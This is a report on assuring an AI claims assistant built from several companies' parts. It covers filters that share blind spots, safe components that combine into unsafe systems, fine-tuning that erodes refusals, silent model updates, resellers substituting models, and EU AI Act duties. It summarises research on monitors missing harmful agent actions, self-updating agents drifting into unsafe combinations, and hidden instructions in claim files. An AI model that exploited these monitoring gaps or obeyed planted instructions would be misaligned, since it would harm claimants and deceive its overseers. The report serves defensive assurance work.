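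Bensalem and colleagues also object that, in the classical theory, any breach of an assumption voids the guarantee. They would like a small breach to weaken the guarantee only a little. For example, a stray page in a claimant's file is surely less dangerous than a stranger's complete medical history. But this approach needs a way to measure how far a situation departs from the assumption, and they acknowledge that none yet exists for the meanings that language models handle.

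Delahaye and Caillaud multiply success rates instead of adding failure rates. They prove that if two parts meet their contracts with probabilities β₁ and β₂, the combination meets both with probability at least β₁ × β₂. Their proof requires the two parts to have separate random inputs, and neither part may control the other's. The claims assistant breaks both conditions if the model and a filter read the same claim file and the filter also reads what the model wrote. The filter's guarantee would then have to hold for anything the model might write, not just for a typical mixture of letters.

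None of these percentages can come from an audit opinion, because reasonable assurance isn't a probability, let alone the probability that the next letter is safe. An insurer could treat every clean opinion as "95%" and calculate that ten of them together give at least 50%, but the opinions would give it no basis for the 95%.

To use the sum, the insurer needs failure rates measured for the same unit, such as one letter, and on similar claims. Each rate is subject to the usual limits of sampling, and the uncertainty accumulates. If three tests each give an upper bound at 95% confidence, the insurer can be only 85% confident, in the worst case, that all three bounds are correct.

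### Two filters with the same blind spots

The sum applies when every part has to work. When parts back each other up, the product fails only if all of them fail. Suppose the developer and the application company each run a filter for medical details, and each filter misses 5% of the harmful letters. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is 25 out of 10,000 harmful letters. If they miss the same letters, they still miss 5%, or 500 out of 10,000.

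Two auditors could each confirm the 5% figure without finding out which of these results is closer to the truth. Overlapping failures lower the total chance of failure when every part has to work, but they make backups much less useful.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often filters miss the same actions when deciding whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Combining that judge with the rules blocked more of these actions than combining it with the second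 judge, even though the rules were less accurate than the second judge, because the rules and the first judge mostly failed on different actions.

Under a stricter scoring method, the typical correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.43. With that correlation, two filters that each miss 5% would together miss 0.05² + 0.43 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.3%, which is about nine times the 0.25% that independent filters would miss.

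These results come from written test cases, with no attacker adapting to the filters. The rules missed more than half of one unfamiliar set of cases, so they are not a reliable second check everywhere. Yang also couldn't establish how much of the overlap came from a weakness the judges share and how much from actions that would be hard for any filter. The distinction matters for improving the filters, but the harmful letters get through in either case.

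In the claims assistant, both filters might run on the same foundation model. A better second filter could be an ordinary program that compares the names and policy numbers in each letter with the claimant's record. Somebody would still have to run the same test letters through both filters and count how many pass both. Neither company's auditor would normally do this.

### When each company relies on the other

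As with the test for hidden instructions, two companies can each leave a job to the other. Suppose the developer assumes that deployers filter the model's outputs for personal information, while the insurer, as deployer, assumes that the model refuses to disclose it. Both could have clean reports even though nobody has tested the filter.

Anyone who applies the composition rule will find this mistake, because the second condition fails when neither company has guaranteed what the other assumes. The case is harder when the promises match but each depends on the other. Applying the rule then involves circular reasoning, which Abadi and Lamport show is valid only in some cases.

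Abadi and Lamport give an example in which two devices send each other numbers. The first promises never to send a 1 as long as it never receives a 2, and the second promises never to send a 2 as long as it never receives a 1. If both keep their promises, neither number is ever sent, because the first device to break its promise would have to do so before receiving the number that releases it. This guarantee fails if "never" is replaced with "eventually". The first device then promises to eventually send a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and the second promises to eventually send a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. If each waits for the other, both keep their promises but neither number is ever sent. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) calls such failures "sins of omission", because they don't happen at any particular moment.

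Many promises about safety work are of the second kind. The developer might promise to retrain the model against any type of leak that a deployer reports, and the insurer might promise to add a filter for any type the developer reports. If neither looks for leaks, no reports arrive, and an auditor who checks how each company handled the reports it received will find no deviations.

The simplest solution is for one company to make a promise that doesn't depend on the other. The most basic rule in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), a paper on checking software in parts, has only one part rely on an assumption, which the other part establishes. The insurer could test the filter every month whether or not the developer has reported anything. Its internal auditor could then check twelve test records a year, and a missing record would be a deviation.

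### Safety elements out of context

Carmakers face much the same problem with parts that suppliers design before they know which car will use them. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the supplier develops the part using assumptions about its context, including the design around it. Someone must later show that the part is consistent with the requirements of the system it is used in.

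Suppose a chip maker designs a processor that could control a car's brakes. It assumes that a separate circuit will restart the processor within a tenth of a second if the processor stops responding. The chip maker states this assumption in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, says that such a manual describes the constraints and the work required for integrating the part. The company building the brakes then has to show that the circuit exists and reacts in time. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the manufacturer Microchip, calls such conditions "assumptions of use" and says that all of them "shall be verified".

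A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a sensor that performs poorly in fog. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of software that plans a car's path, describes a similar procedure. The supplier documents its assumptions, the part's known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. It can also derive a target for how often each weakness may occur. The carmaker then checks whether the assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

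A list of customer controls in a SOC 2 report contains some of the same information as a safety manual, but the car standards require the integrator to check that information. The service auditor only warns that customers' controls must work, and an insurer can buy the claims assistant without showing anyone that its own controls work. An insurance regulator or a large application company could copy the car industry's rule by requiring evidence for every assumption before the assistant handles a real claim.

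*Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in applying the method across carmakers, their direct suppliers and chip makers. The method would be even harder to apply to AI. A supplier is supposed to verify its part for every possible configuration or justify leaving some out. That is demanding for a chip with a limited number of settings and impossible for a language model that accepts almost any text. An assumption about a restart time is also much easier to check than the assumption that "the claims files resemble those we tested".

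Carmakers now have a separate specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it covers the AI model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function. Carmakers therefore still need to assess the complete function, even with separate rules for AI.

### Safe parts in an unsafe product

Even if every stated assumption holds, the parts can interact in ways no contract covers. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines a cascading failure as one element's failure causing others in the same item to fail. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" more broadly, for effects that build up as models, guardrails, prompts and tools act on one another's outputs. In this broader sense, a cascade can do harm even if no component fails.

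Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A language model then responds as if to a crisis. A remark about a stressful day has become a high-priority case with a formal report, although each component did roughly what its supplier intended.

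The claims assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose the developer has trained the model to put warnings at the end of its answers. The application company limits each answer to 200 words, and the insurer's screen shows the handler only the first paragraph. Each choice is reasonable, but together they could hide the warning "this file may contain another person's records".

According to Neumann and Singh, audits of foundation models mostly test the model alone or change one component while holding the others fixed. Audits of applications examine the final behaviour and may show that something went wrong, but often cannot show which interaction caused it. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, likewise finds that many benchmarks test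 a single boundary between components, while real failures cross several.

Better component tests can't solve the problem completely. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents may be able to do a forbidden thing together even if neither can do it alone. For example, one agent at the insurer might be able to read medical histories but not contact anyone outside, while another can send letters but not read the histories. If they can exchange messages, they can leak a diagnosis. Neither has broken its guarantee, but the first condition of the composition rule fails because "neither agent can leak alone" doesn't imply "they cannot leak together".

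Spera acknowledges that logicians and security specialists have long known the underlying phenomenon. Spera also examines 900 records of AI systems using several tools and finds that 42.6% include a step that needs two or more capabilities at once. Such steps are usually harmless, so the figure measures how common the necessary structure is, not how often it leads to danger.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues against approving agents one by one. The same argument applies to models and filters. Suppose model 1 is safe with filter 2, and model 2 is safe with filter 1. Any list of approved components that permits both pairs must include all four components, so it also permits model 1 with filter 1, which may be unsafe. An approval therefore has to specify the combination.

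The best experimental evidence comes from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools. In one of its illustrations, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a group that may use the agent's bank accounts, and an update to the memory adds an account. Either change alone is safe, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

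The researchers paired updates to different components, none of them designed as an attack, and ran each task four ways: with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the first three runs were safe and the updates had not made the agent less useful. On a set of banking tasks, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs were unsafe together. On two other benchmarks, the figures were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243.

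They then tested groups of three updates. On the banking tasks, 15 of 138 groups were unsafe even though every smaller combination of their updates was safe, so testing every pair would have missed them. The same was true of 3 of 578 groups on one of the other benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues used a single language model and did not try to estimate how often such failures occur in practice. The large difference between 14% and 1.5% is a good reason not to apply either figure to the claims assistant. But the experiment shows that ordinary changes, each of which passed its own test, can combine into an unsafe system. One team could see all the components of the agents in the experiment, whereas the companies in a supply chain may make changes without telling one another.

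### What end-to-end tests can repair

Testing the finished product end to end can detect failures caused by shared blind spots, unstated assumptions and cascades without anyone having to identify those causes first. It can also put a much tighter limit on the overall failure rate than adding up the separate rates. If the insurer examines 3,000 randomly chosen letters and finds no leaks, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of similar letters contain one.

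However, the test covers only what happens while it runs. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of catching unsafe combinations, including their own monitor, which predicts which components may interact and checks actions that bring them together. The table gives the results for the 22 failures on the banking tasks.

| Method | Failures left | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test the whole agent after each update | 6 | 77 seconds |
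| Check every action as the agent runs | 1 | 104 seconds |
| Check only actions that involve a predicted combination | 2 | 33 seconds |

Re-testing the whole agent took 1,200 extra runs per update and still left more than a quarter of the failures, because a dangerous combination may not occur during the test. The monitor the researchers designed did well, but they also evaluated it themselves. Such a monitor also needs access to every component. For the claims assistant, the application company could probably watch its own software and the model's outputs, but not the developer's internal safeguards or everything the insurer does with a letter.

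A system can also pass an end-to-end test with a useless filter. Suppose the model by itself puts another person's details in one letter in 10,000. In a test of 30,000 letters, the filter would have only about three leaks to catch, and there would be a 5% chance of seeing no leaks with the filter switched off. To find out whether the filter works, someone has to bypass the model and send the filter letters with planted details. A filter that misses 5% would let through about 15 of 300 such letters. The insurer would then know how much protection the filter would provide if a later version of the model leaked more often.

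The time testing takes is the other limit. If a person needs two minutes to judge a letter, 3,000 letters take 100 hours and 30,000 take 1,000. That is feasible for one product with one set of settings. But if the application company serves 300 insurers, each with its own templates, filters and document sources, testing 30,000 letters for each would take 300,000 hours, and much of the work might have to be repeated for every new model version. Automated judges would reduce the hours but would also make errors, perhaps the same ones the filters make.

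The application company can reduce the amount of testing by offering fewer combinations. If it offered six standard set-ups instead of 300 individual ones, it could test them all in 6,000 hours and list them in its report. An insurer that wanted a different set-up could pay for the extra test.

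## Fine-tuning, updates and substitution after the report

A type 2 report covers a past period, but customers rely on it afterwards. Suppose the application company's report covers January to June 2026, its auditor signs it on 20 August, and the insurer reads it in December. By then the application company may have fine-tuned the claims assistant again, the developer may have updated the foundation model, and a host may be running a cheaper model than the one it names.

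Such changes affect some of the report's evidence less than the rest. If the auditor found that the application company tested every version before release, the insurer has some reason to expect that it tested October's version too. But a failure rate measured in June applies only to the version tested then. If the company releases three versions in six months, showing that each one fails on fewer than one letter in 10,000 takes about 90,000 trials, compared with 30,000 for a single version.

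### Changes during and after the reporting period

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of ISAE 3402 requires the description in a type 2 report to include relevant changes during the period. In one of its specimen reports, a company's automated check on loan payments fails for part of the period because of a programming error. The company corrects the program, and the auditor finds that the corrected version works but still qualifies the opinion. The report gives the dates when the faulty and corrected versions were in use. With dates like these, an insurer could find and reopen the claims that a faulty version of the assistant had handled.

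The auditor must also ask about events between the end of the period and the date of the report. If an event would have changed the report and the company has not disclosed it, the auditor must do so. In the example, this covers the seven weeks from 1 July to 20 August. A routine new version of the assistant in July might not need to be disclosed, because it does not affect whether the controls worked from January to June. After 20 August, the auditor has no duty to do more work.

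Reports therefore warn readers against projecting the results into the future, because controls may become inadequate or fail. The PCAOB lets auditors extend the warning to "the failure to make needed changes to the system or controls". This wording suits AI products well because, even if nobody altered the assistant after June, it could make more mistakes once the insurer started selling a type of policy that the assistant had never handled.

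The customer's auditor has to deal with the gap. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing companies' financial controls, calls for more work if significant time has passed since the tests in the report. The auditor asks the customer's managers whether they know of any changes at the service organization, such as new contacts, different reports, revised contracts or processing errors. The need for further evidence grows with the time elapsed, the importance of the service, and the number and seriousness of the errors and changes. The questions suit a payroll customer, who would probably notice a new report format. But the insurer's managers could answer no to all of them in good faith after a model update, because the assistant's screen would look the same.

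### Gap letters

Many service organizations cover the interval with a gap letter, or bridge letter, in which management states that its controls have not changed significantly since the last report. In *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods*, Foster-Key and Behl of the accounting firm Grant Thornton stress that no auditor prepares, signs or validates the letter, and that it contains no test results. One client expected the firm to write the letter, but the client's management had to issue it, with a disclaimer that the auditor had not reviewed it.

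No formal rule limits the period a gap letter can cover. Foster-Key and Behl say that financial auditors generally don't want to rely on one for more than three months. In their example, a report runs to the end of September 2025 and the letter covers October to December. The application company's report ends in June, so a three-month letter would cover only July to September, and the insurer would have neither a report nor a letter for October to December.

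The contents of these letters aren't standardized either. Linford & Co notes that the AICPA's guidance on SOC reports sets no requirements for them, and suggests listing known material changes and reminding customers of their own controls. According to Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter*, the company signs letters for one of its products four times a year, only for its SOC 1 type 2 report, and will not write one for an individual customer.

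Foster-Key and Behl advise against using a gap letter after significant changes to a company's controls, and suggest an interim report or an earlier audit instead. This leaves a loophole for AI products, because the application company could replace the foundation model in September, follow its usual release procedure, and truthfully state in the letter that its controls had not changed. The insurer should ask for a letter that also lists every model version in use since the report and the date each one went live. Management could still get the list wrong, but the insurer could compare it with the version numbers in its own logs.

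### What fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can undo some of the safety training that the developer tested. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured this on models that others had fine-tuned and shared on a public website.

The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the developer's own version, which had been through safety training. They drew 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, used about 40% for scoring, and kept the rest to develop a repair. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. For example, a model gains points by refusing harmful requests and loses points by refusing harmless ones. The table shows the average change in points after fine-tuning.

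| Original model | Models compared | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The average loss of 4.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B is somewhat misleading. One of the eight models is the raw model, before the developer's safety training, and it scored 17.5 points lower than the finished version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

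Results also varied widely around the averages. The four models based on Qwen3-1.7B were slightly better on average at refusing harmful requests, but one of them, Sushi-Coder, lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5. An application company therefore cannot conclude from a small average effect that its own fine-tuning is safe, even if it changed the model only slightly. Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the internal pattern associated with refusals. The pattern had hardly moved in Sushi-Coder, yet the model's overall score fell more than that of any other model in its group.

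These figures do not represent fine-tuned models in general, because Han and Takahashi chose models with good documentation and deliberately included some whose makers had weakened their safeguards. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Han and Takahashi cite a 2023 finding that fine-tuning even on harmless data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. They also cite more recent work on "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others. If the application company fine-tunes the assistant on past claims and then tests only its recommendations, it could miss that the assistant will now help a claimant forge a medical report. The company should therefore also repeat the developer's general safety tests.

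Some of the damage may be repairable. Han and Takahashi identified the internal pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests in the original model, then made a small change to the fine-tuned models' weights to strengthen it. For models fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the average score for refusing harmful requests from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. But three of the fine-tuned models did worse overall after the repair, and the score for answering harmless requests fell a further 7.6 points in those based on Qwen3.5-27B. A developer could offer one such repair to everyone who builds on its model, but each fine-tuner would still have to test the result. Nobody has yet tested these repairs against attackers who adapt to them.

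### What the developer can still vouch for

Under paragraph A2 of ISAE 3402, a service organization may be unable to vouch for the design of a system that its customer designed. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service is in much the same position. The application company chooses the examples and the goal, while the developer runs the training and hosts the result. The developer knows how the original model behaved, but it may never have seen the claims files and cannot judge whether the examples are fair. If the application company downloads the weights and trains the model elsewhere, the developer knows even less. (Whether fine-tuning also makes the application company the model's provider in law is a separate matter.)

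| Matter | Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Fine-tuning from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and approval of the original model | Yes | Yes |
| The customer started from the model that the developer tested | Yes | Only if the customer checks the file |
| The training used the data and settings that the customer chose | Yes | No |
| Only authorized people can alter the adapted model | Yes, while the developer hosts it | No |
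| Filters outside the model still work | Yes, if the developer runs them | No |
| The adapted model is safe for claims work | No | No |

The developer's auditor can test everything marked "yes" in the table. For the rest, paragraph A2 suggests two narrower engagements. An auditor can carry out agreed tests and report the findings without an overall opinion, or report on whether the controls operated as described. Either would let the developer show that it trained the model as instructed, without implying that the instructions were good.

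The developer could also run its standard safety tests on every adapted model before hosting it, and give the application company the scores from before and after the adaptation. The company would learn, for example, that its model now obeys 4% of hidden instructions instead of 1%. It would still have to decide whether that was acceptable for claims files.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

A model can also change without the application company doing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes a case at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Customers have been able to request "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but the model behind that name has gone through several versions. DeepSeek explains in its changelog that it kept this name and another, "deepseek-coder", for backward compatibility when it upgraded both to its V2.5 model.

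That motive is reasonable, because customers' software kept working without changes. But an auditor who tested "deepseek-chat" before the upgrade would have tested a different model from the one customers used afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience without public disclosure, so an upgrade recorded in a changelog may not count as silent, even if customers who never read the changelog don't know about it.

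An AI system's behaviour can change even if the underlying model doesn't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). Drawing on statements from Grok's developer, xAI, the paper attributes the incidents to rogue employees or bad updates. A customer who checked only the model's version number would not have noticed the changes.

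Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine developers disclose about such changes. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

| Disclosure | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered model versions | 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 |
| Compares the safety of different versions | 6 |
| Documents a version that customers can fix in place | 5 |
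| Publishes a list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Lets an outsider match a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

The zero in the last row matters most for assurance. A developer may publish excellent tests of a model, but its customers cannot independently confirm that this model is answering their requests. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only public information and ordinary access, and a large customer might be able to negotiate more.

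Outsiders can detect some changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a model the same short request every hour and compares the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where software sends requests to a model) at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The providers did not confirm these changes, so some may be false alarms, and a real change may be harmless.

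### Whether a host serves the model it names

A host can save money by answering requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The clearest evidence concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, found them in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services.

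The researchers used a fingerprinting method, which sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the check, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. In a trial with known models, the method was right 96% of the time. A match is evidence that a reseller has substituted a model, but it doesn't prove substitution or show intent.

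The differences in quality could be large. On questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' versions did worse on some safety tests and better on others. Under one type of attack, a reseller's version of GPT-5 mini scored twice as high for harmful answers as the official model, while the resellers' versions of Gemini scored lower than the official one. An evaluator who tested a model through a reseller might publish results for a model other than the one named.

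Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal a substitution. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" gave answers that resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests of the two models, GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, but on competition mathematics they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. If the application company tested the assistant only on simple claims, it might not notice a substitution that affected the complicated ones.

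These resellers are not typical of the companies that host models for large businesses. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four have since closed. Even an endpoint that passed the tests could not be trusted indefinitely, because the service could switch models the next day.

A more careful host might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts choose different settings, which make all their answers a little more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would produce.

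The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints they classed as honest and on artificial mixtures of real answers from two models. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in access fees. The false alarm rate was below 7% on every honest endpoint. When a cheaper model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations tested.

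One failure matters for version control. The test never detected a 10% share, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, run on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The method also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

For private models, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, using the limits of each model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, even if they were a random sample.

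A false accusation of substitution could end a contract. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that tests based on a model's text can wrongly indicate substitution when an honest host adds its own system prompt. Its method uses the software tools a model chooses in set situations, and it distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. If such a test suggested substitution, the application company could request and review the host's deployment records before making any accusation.

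### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer may have no continuing service for an auditor to examine. The developer can publish a corrected version or a warning, but it can't replace or withdraw existing copies or see how people use them, and it may not know who has them.

An auditor could still examine how the developer trained, tested and approved the model before release. After release, a type 2 report could cover little more than the developer's handling of reported weaknesses. The application company would need its own controls for everything a hosted service might otherwise provide, including filters, usage monitoring and a way to learn about newly discovered flaws.

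In return, the application company gets a model that nobody else can change. The company can calculate a digital fingerprint of the downloaded file, test that file, and confirm every month that the same file is still running. Its auditor can check the records without the developer's help. For a company with the staff to run its own machines, open weights therefore solve the problem of unannounced model updates better than a developer's promise to give notice.

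Downloadable models also help attackers. A fraudster can download the model a fine-tuned assistant is based on and try thousands of hidden instructions in private, where no developer can detect the attempts or close the account. Some of the instructions that succeed may also work on the fine-tuned assistant.

If another company hosts the open model, that host becomes the supplier whose controls need examining. Hosts may run the same published weights quite differently. Besides the 26 endpoints in its main study, *API-TAIL* lists ten that used heavily compressed weights, documented adding their own system prompts, or ignored a customer's setting for how varied the answers should be. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of seven hosts met three of their four disclosure criteria, but that disclosure of compression and changes to the underlying model was incomplete. A useful report would state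 which file the host runs, at what precision and with what added instructions.

### Deciding when to test again

Under AS 2201, a financial auditor can establish a baseline by testing an automated control once. In later years, the auditor may rely on that result instead of repeating the test if the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work and the program has not changed. The PCAOB considers this method especially effective for purchased software that the buyer cannot modify.

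Even an unchanged program can stop working correctly. For example, a program that calculates interest also depends on a table of rates, and a check designed for positive amounts stops working if negative amounts appear in the file. The auditor must also renew the baseline after a period that depends on factors such as the consequences of an error.

ISAE 3402 doesn't let a service auditor reduce testing in this way from one period to the next, but the application company could use the idea to schedule its own tests. The baseline would be a test of a particular model version, with its instructions, filters, document sources and settings, on particular types of claims. Because a language model's answers vary, the result would have to be a measured failure rate instead of a single successful test.

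Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or retesting: new capabilities, changes in behaviour and changes to components. The PCAOB's method suggests adding changes in use and the passage of time. For the claims assistant, the triggers might look like this.

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A new model version or further fine-tuning | Repeat all tests on the finished assistant |
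| Behaviour | Recommendations change on more than 5 of 500 fixed test files | Find the cause and test the affected types of claim |
| Capability | The assistant can now send letters itself | Test the new action, including with hidden instructions |
| Use | The insurer adds flood claims | Test accuracy on flood claims before they go live |
| Time | Twelve months since the last full test | Repeat all tests with new files |

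The application company should set these limits in advance. Otherwise, a manager with a release deadline can decide that a change is too small to matter. The limits also have to be practical. If correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions triggered 30,000 trials, staff might leave more serious mistakes uncorrected too. A short test on the 500 fixed files would be enough for such edits, though it could not rule out a new failure that affects one claim in 10,000.

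The tests should also compare individual results, not just averages. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses "negative flips", cases that an older version handled correctly and a newer one gets wrong. Suppose a new version corrects 300 mistakes on 10,000 past claims and makes 100 new ones. Its accuracy rises by two percentage points, but if the new mistakes all concern back injuries, the application company should fix them before release.

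### Version pinning, notices and model identity

Retesting is easier if the application company can choose when to change models. Version pinning lets a customer request one fixed version instead of whichever is newest. Only five of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study documented a fixed version. Pinning also fixes only the model, so it would not have prevented the changes to Grok's system prompt. A company that stays on an old version too long may miss a correction it needs, then have to move in a hurry when the developer retires that version. Pinning is most useful for gaining a few weeks to test the replacement.

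Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. A developer could reasonably consider a stricter safety filter immaterial, even if it stops the insurer's assistant from reading files about assaults. The contract should therefore list the changes that require notice, including changes to filters, system prompts and the routing of requests between models as well as to the model itself. Each notice should give the date and the version affected.

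Unlike a pin or a notice, a signed model identity could prove which model is running. The developer would sign a digital fingerprint of the model it tested. Special hardware in the host's machines would report the fingerprint of the loaded model, and the customer's software would compare the two. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have evaluated trusted hardware of this kind, but none of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study published anything that would let outsiders make the comparison.

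Such a signature would identify the model but would not show that it is safe. It would have to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the weights, or the host could change the prompt and filters without invalidating the signature. After fine-tuning, the fingerprint would no longer match the developer's, so the application company would have to sign the adapted model. This would at least make clear whose tests applied to that model.

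Continuous monitoring needs less cooperation from the developer. Hourly checks with the log-probability method would cost about 14 cents a year at one commercial model's prices, but many services don't reveal the log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that needs only the model's text output and costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. Customers may need permission to run such tests. In Abraham and Bucknall's study, six of the nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent evaluation.

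Monitoring also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a false alarm rate of 7% would raise between three and four a year, and each would need investigating. The application company should decide beforehand who investigates and who can return to the previous version or send every claim to a handler in the meantime. Its auditor could then select past alarms and check how long each response took.

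## Legal duties, liability and incentives

The application company can leave the developer's controls out of its audit report, but the law has its own rules for who owes a duty and who is liable for harm. Suppose a claimant writes "my back went" on a claim form, the assistant misreads the phrase, and a hurried handler confirms the refusal of a valid $40,000 claim. The claimant has to find out who owed them a duty, who holds the records and who can pay.

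### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, broadly the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The deployer has fewer duties. For the claims assistant, the application company would be the provider and the insurer the deployer.

However, the assistant may not be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but does not mention decisions on claims. Whether the rules apply could therefore depend on what the insurer uses the product for.

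Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The insurer could inadvertently become the provider of a high-risk system, without changing any code, if it started using the assistant's summaries of medical files to set health insurance premiums.

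The application company would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the insurer comply. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system must not become a high-risk one. A sentence in the application company's terms could therefore leave the insurer with a provider's duties but no right to the evidence it needs to fulfil them.

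Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even open-source ones. The agreement requirement gives an application company a better basis for requesting evidence than a carve-out does. But the article leaves the details to the two companies, and a small application company may have to accept whatever the developer offers.

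Article 26 of the amended AI Act sets out the deployer's duties (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the assistant were high-risk, the insurer would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the system and, if it identified certain risks, warn the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It would also have to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with their own governance rules.

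None of these duties applies yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, explains that the start date of the rules for Annex III uses has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

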